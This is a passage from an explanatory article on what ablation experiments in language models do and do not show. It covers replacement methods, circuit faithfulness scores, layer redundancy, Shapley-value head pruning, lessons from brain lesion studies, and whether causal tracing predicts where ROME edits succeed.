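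Size is unlikely to be the only factor. The 7-billion-weight model that McGrath and colleagues tested recovered about 70% of the loss, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size recovered 32%. The two experiments used different tasks and removed different parts, and Gupta and colleagues tested only one kind of sentence.

Removing a component can therefore have little effect even when that component normally plays a large role. GPT-2's name movers normally do most of the copying of the name, yet removing all three barely reduces the model's performance. An improvement after removal also doesn't prove that the removed part was defective. The heads that Nguyen and colleagues removed to improve arithmetic may push towards wrong answers, but they may also keep the model from being overconfident on other text, or support the right answer while later components overcompensate for their loss.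 Accuracy on arithmetic isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Measuring each head's direct effect on the correct answer would show whether it supports that answer, and measuring log-loss on ordinary text would help to show whether it limits overconfidence.

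## Which conclusions about function does an ablation support?

An ablation compares the intact network with one altered version, and the result applies to one set of inputs, one metric and one replacement for the part's output. If the score changes reliably, the part affects the output under those conditions. People often go further and conclude that the part is necessary or sufficient for the task, that it computes some particular thing or, when the score doesn't change, that it is useless.

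A part is necessary if the network cannot do the task without it, whichever reasonable replacement researchers use. It is sufficient if the network can still do the task with that part in place and everything else removed, which takes a separate experiment to test. Neither result shows what the part computes. Removing the embedding would destroy GPT-2's performance on the name task, but the embedding doesn't choose between Mary and John. To show that a head copies names, researchers have to examine what it attends to and which logits it raises across many inputs. The claim that a part is useless is the hardest to support, because it covers every task and every state of the rest of the network.

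### How the replacement changes the result

Li and Janson use as a benchmark the constant that harms predictions least when it replaces a component's output. Every replacement that ignores the current input loses the same information, so any damage beyond the benchmark comes from false information the replacement adds. A random replacement can't do better on average than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the values it could take.

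They compared the methods on the name task, using every attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small. The table shows how much of each method's measured loss remains when the best constant replaces the component's output. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches that of a more careful test, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

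| Replacement | Loss remaining with the best constant (median component) | Rank correlation with the different-names test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting a zero rather than from losing information. Zero ablation was also the worst way to tell which components matter most.

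The best constant would be a risky choice in a search for beneficial ablations. Li and Janson choose it so that the ablated model's predictions match the intact model's. If someone instead chose it to maximise correct answers, the constant itself could produce the gain. For example, it could raise the logit of "female" on every biography, which would help a model biased towards "male" even if the removed part had done no harm.

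Comparing different replacements for a head's output can also help explain a gain. If zero ablation raises accuracy but mean ablation, which keeps the head's average output, does not, the harm probably comes from something the head adds regardless of the input, such as a constant preference for one label.

### Circuits that outscore the whole network

A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that researchers believe performs a task. To test whether it is sufficient, they ablate everything else and calculate its "faithfulness":

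faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / whole model's logit difference × 100%

Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit for the name task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit by ablating individual connections instead of whole components, using resampling instead of the mean, or ablating at every word position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. Scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit's output favors the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's output does. The version that best matches the original hypothesis ablates connections at specific word positions, and its median score was well above 100%.

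A score above 100% means that removing most of the network increased the correct name's lead, which makes it a beneficial ablation on a large scale. This doesn't establish that the removed parts are defective, because the whole model already gets nearly all of these sentences right, and the same circuit falls short of the whole model when the removed parts are replaced in other ways.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the whole model's. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Dividing the average differences gives a faithfulness of 100%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging percentages raised the real circuit's score substantially. They also found that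 scores varied widely between sentences. A few reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the whole model's logit difference is close to zero.

There may be no correct score for a component's importance. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The algorithm uses one connection only to pass on each character's position, which is the same for every input. That connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves the position information, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Both results are accurate, and which one is relevant depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

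Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The methods relied on resampling, but the circuit treated as the correct answer was based on zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

### What makes a layer redundant?

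*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) makes a similar point about whole layers. Copying one layer's weights over another's tests whether the first layer can replace the second. Swapping the positions of two layers tests whether their order matters. Deleting a layer instead tests whether the network still works without it.

In GPT-2 Medium, copying and swapping positions gave similar results. In Qwen3-8B, the two methods identified different layers as safe to delete, and deleting the layers chosen by swapping did several times less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting either set of layers did about the same damage.

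Garcia also tried choosing layers by how similar their outputs are, using a standard measure called CKA. In Qwen3-8B, this method selected layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Trading places selected layer 17, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Deleting three layers raised it by 24.3% with CKA and 10.2% with trading places. Calling a layer redundant therefore means little without naming the test, and a layer that one test identifies as redundant may still be important.

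### Necessary for one task, or for every task?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. The researchers used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. They estimated every component's effect on the answer for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new questions.

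They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the components and once with single neurons.

| Components | Share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

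On most tasks, removing the task's circuit of heads and layers did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, so the comparison with random components doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered so little of what mattered for any single example that they hardly describe how the model does the task.

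Part of the explanation is that some components are necessary for nearly every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward layers. Addition was a partial exception to the general pattern. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy at addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks.

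The circuit found also depends heavily on the method of estimating effects. Two methods' circuits of heads and layers for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Random removals are a useful control, but results from only a few of them can mislead. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses standard attention in six of its 24 layers and a substitute that needs less computation in the rest. Removing the six attention layers lowered average accuracy on five tests from 47.6% to 21.0%, and removing six random layers lowered it to 20.6%. Many of the test scores after removal were near or below the level of guessing and had little room to fall further, so the similar averages are weak evidence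 that the choice of layers is unimportant.

Perplexity gave a different result, rising from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers and to an average of 41,154 over five random removals. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing the attention layers is less damaging than removing arbitrary ones, though they advise caution because the random results vary so much. The caution is justified because one random set included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. A typical random removal therefore did less damage than removing the attention layers.

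### Two parts that hide each other's effects

Removing parts one at a time can mislead, even with a perfect replacement and unlimited data. The table gives invented accuracy scores for two networks, each with two removable parts, A and B. In one network the parts are duplicates, so either can do the job alone, while in the other they oppose each other.

| Parts in place | Duplicates | Opposed pair |
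|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 70 |
| A only | 80 | 80 |
| B only | 80 | 60 |
| Both (intact network) | 80 | 70 |

Removing either of the two duplicate components doesn't change the score, so each looks useless, but removing both lowers it by 20 points. In the pair with opposing effects, removing A lowers the score by 10 points, removing B raises it by 10, and removing both leaves it unchanged. Someone who tested only the removal of A and B together would miss both effects.

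The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total effect among the parts. Start with all the parts removed and put them back one at a time in some order. Each part gets credit for the change in score when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, v is the score, S is the set of parts already in place when part i is restored, and the sum covers all n! orders.

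With duplicates, A adds 20 points if it returns first and nothing if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 10. B's is also 10. In the opposed pair, A adds 10 points in either order and B subtracts 10, so their values are 10 and −10. The values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the one with every part removed, which is 20 points for the duplicates and 0 for the opposed pair.

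A has the same Shapley value in both networks, although removing it doesn't change the score in one and lowers it by 10 points in the other. The value averages a part's effect over many damaged versions of the network, most of which nobody would use. It can even have the wrong sign for deciding whether to remove a part. Suppose the scores are 70 with neither part, 76 with only A, 50 with only B and 80 with both. B subtracts 20 points if it is restored first and adds 4 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is −8. Yet removing B from the intact network would lower the score by 4 points.

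### Pruning heads in a multilingual model

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used Shapley values to look for attention heads that serve one language and interfere with others. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 attention heads, and trained it further, on English examples only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it in 15 languages.

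The Shapley value is useful here because its sign indicates whether a head helps or harms the model's predictions. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the loss is to each one, regardless of whether the head raises or lowers the loss. A harmful head and a helpful one can therefore get the same score.

With 144 heads there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so Held and Yang estimated the values from random orderings of the heads. They sampled only cases where at least half of the heads were present, which keeps the estimates closer to the effect of removing a head from a nearly intact model. For each language they used 512 development questions, removed the heads whose values were very likely negative, and measured accuracy on separate test questions. They repeated this for a second task, labelling words by part of speech.

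| Task | Heads removed | Intact | Random heads removed | Negative heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, average of 15 languages | 4 to 9 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 75.2 |
| Sentence pairs, Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Sentence pairs, Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Word labelling, Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Word labelling, Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 62.6 |

On sentence pairs, removing the heads that the search identified as harmful raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.6 points on average, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it by 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered. In word labelling, accuracy rose in six of 13 languages. It did not change in the other seven because the search found no harmful heads to remove.

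The largest gain, 12.4 points in Chinese word labelling, is harder to interpret. Held and Yang write that random pruning has no effect or does harm, but it raised accuracy on this task by 5.1 points. Removing almost any 18 heads would therefore have produced about 40% of the gain.

One head, the fifth in layer six, had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for each of the other 14 languages. These values are consistent with a compromise between tasks, but they don't show what the head does for Swahili. Held and Yang show the head linking the endings of two Swahili verb forms, but only in one example. They also treat attention to the markers between sentences as a sign that the input contains nothing relevant to a head. By that measure, the head was inactive in 56% of Swahili inputs and only 41% of the others.

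### Lessons from brain lesions

Neurologists have long tried to infer what parts of the brain do from the effects of damage. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) describe two common patterns. In a single dissociation, damage to one region disrupts one ability but not another. In a double dissociation, damage to a second region also disrupts the second ability but not the first. Doshi and colleagues found a double dissociation between two sets of neurons in their arithmetic network.

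A double dissociation is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used neuroscience methods on a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*.

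The chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the transistor that was removed. The logic of double dissociation would wrongly imply that the chip has separate parts for the two games. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor "grossly misleading". They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. For a language model, this favours narrow tests that vary one thing at a time over broad benchmarks.

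Brain damage can also improve performance. Narinder Kapur described such cases in a 1996 article and called the effect paradoxical functional facilitation. *Positive Clinical Neuroscience*, a 2013 review by Kapur, Cole and colleagues, gives the example of people with amnesia, who can do better than healthy people on a learning task that rewards forgetting earlier associations. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites a matchstick puzzle that 82% of patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe solved, compared with 43% of healthy participants. The task in the amnesia example penalised memory, which is useful almost everywhere else, so the result doesn't show that memory is a defect. Likewise, an attention head whose removal improves arithmetic may be useful for most other tasks.

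A second injury can even undo the effects of the first. In experiments published in 1966, James Sprague removed part of the cortex on the right side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped noticing things on their left. Much of this deficit disappeared after he damaged the left superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* discusses one possible explanation, that the second injury removes a source of inhibition. Similarly, in the opposed pair, removing A lowers the score from 70 to 60, and removing B as well restores it to 70.

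Because of such effects, Zavaglia and colleagues argue that correctly inferring each region's contribution requires comparing all combinations of intact and damaged regions. They calculated Shapley values from data on 148 stroke patients, dividing each side of the brain into eight regions. This gave 256 possible combinations per side, but they had fewer than 80 patients for each, so they trained a model to predict the missing scores. For eight heads in a language model, researchers could test all 256 combinations directly.

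### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a network stores a fact shows where to change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works roughly like an ablation in reverse. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings so that GPT-J could no longer give the answer, then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

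Researchers edited the facts with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that causal tracing had placed near that layer (correlation −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

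ROME worked so well that there was little variation to explain. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% of variation explained by the choice of layer may mostly reflect the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on ROME's high success rate. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to what an ablation does. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

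A change in one layer may override information that other layers add to the residual stream. If so, causal tracing can correctly identify where the information normally is without showing where a change would work best.

Truncating a matrix in GPT-J's last layer can correct a wrong answer, but this doesn't show that the error began in that layer. It may have begun in an earlier one.

### What to conclude from each result

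| Result of the ablation | What it supports | What it does not support | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The rest of the network can do this task without the part | The part is useless, or does nothing in the intact network | Measure its direct effect, then remove it together with parts that might replace it |
| Harm | The part affects this task, or the replacement disrupts it | The part performs the task, or serves only this task | Use other replacements, compare with many random removals of the same size, and test unrelated tasks |
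| Gain | On this task and metric, the network does better without the part's normal output | The part is defective, or the network is better overall | Confirm the gain on new questions and with a better prompt, then look for tasks and ordinary text on which the network gets worse |
| Harm to one task only | This task depends on the part more than the other tasks tested do | The part exists for this task | Look for a second part with the opposite pattern, then examine what each part computes on many inputs |
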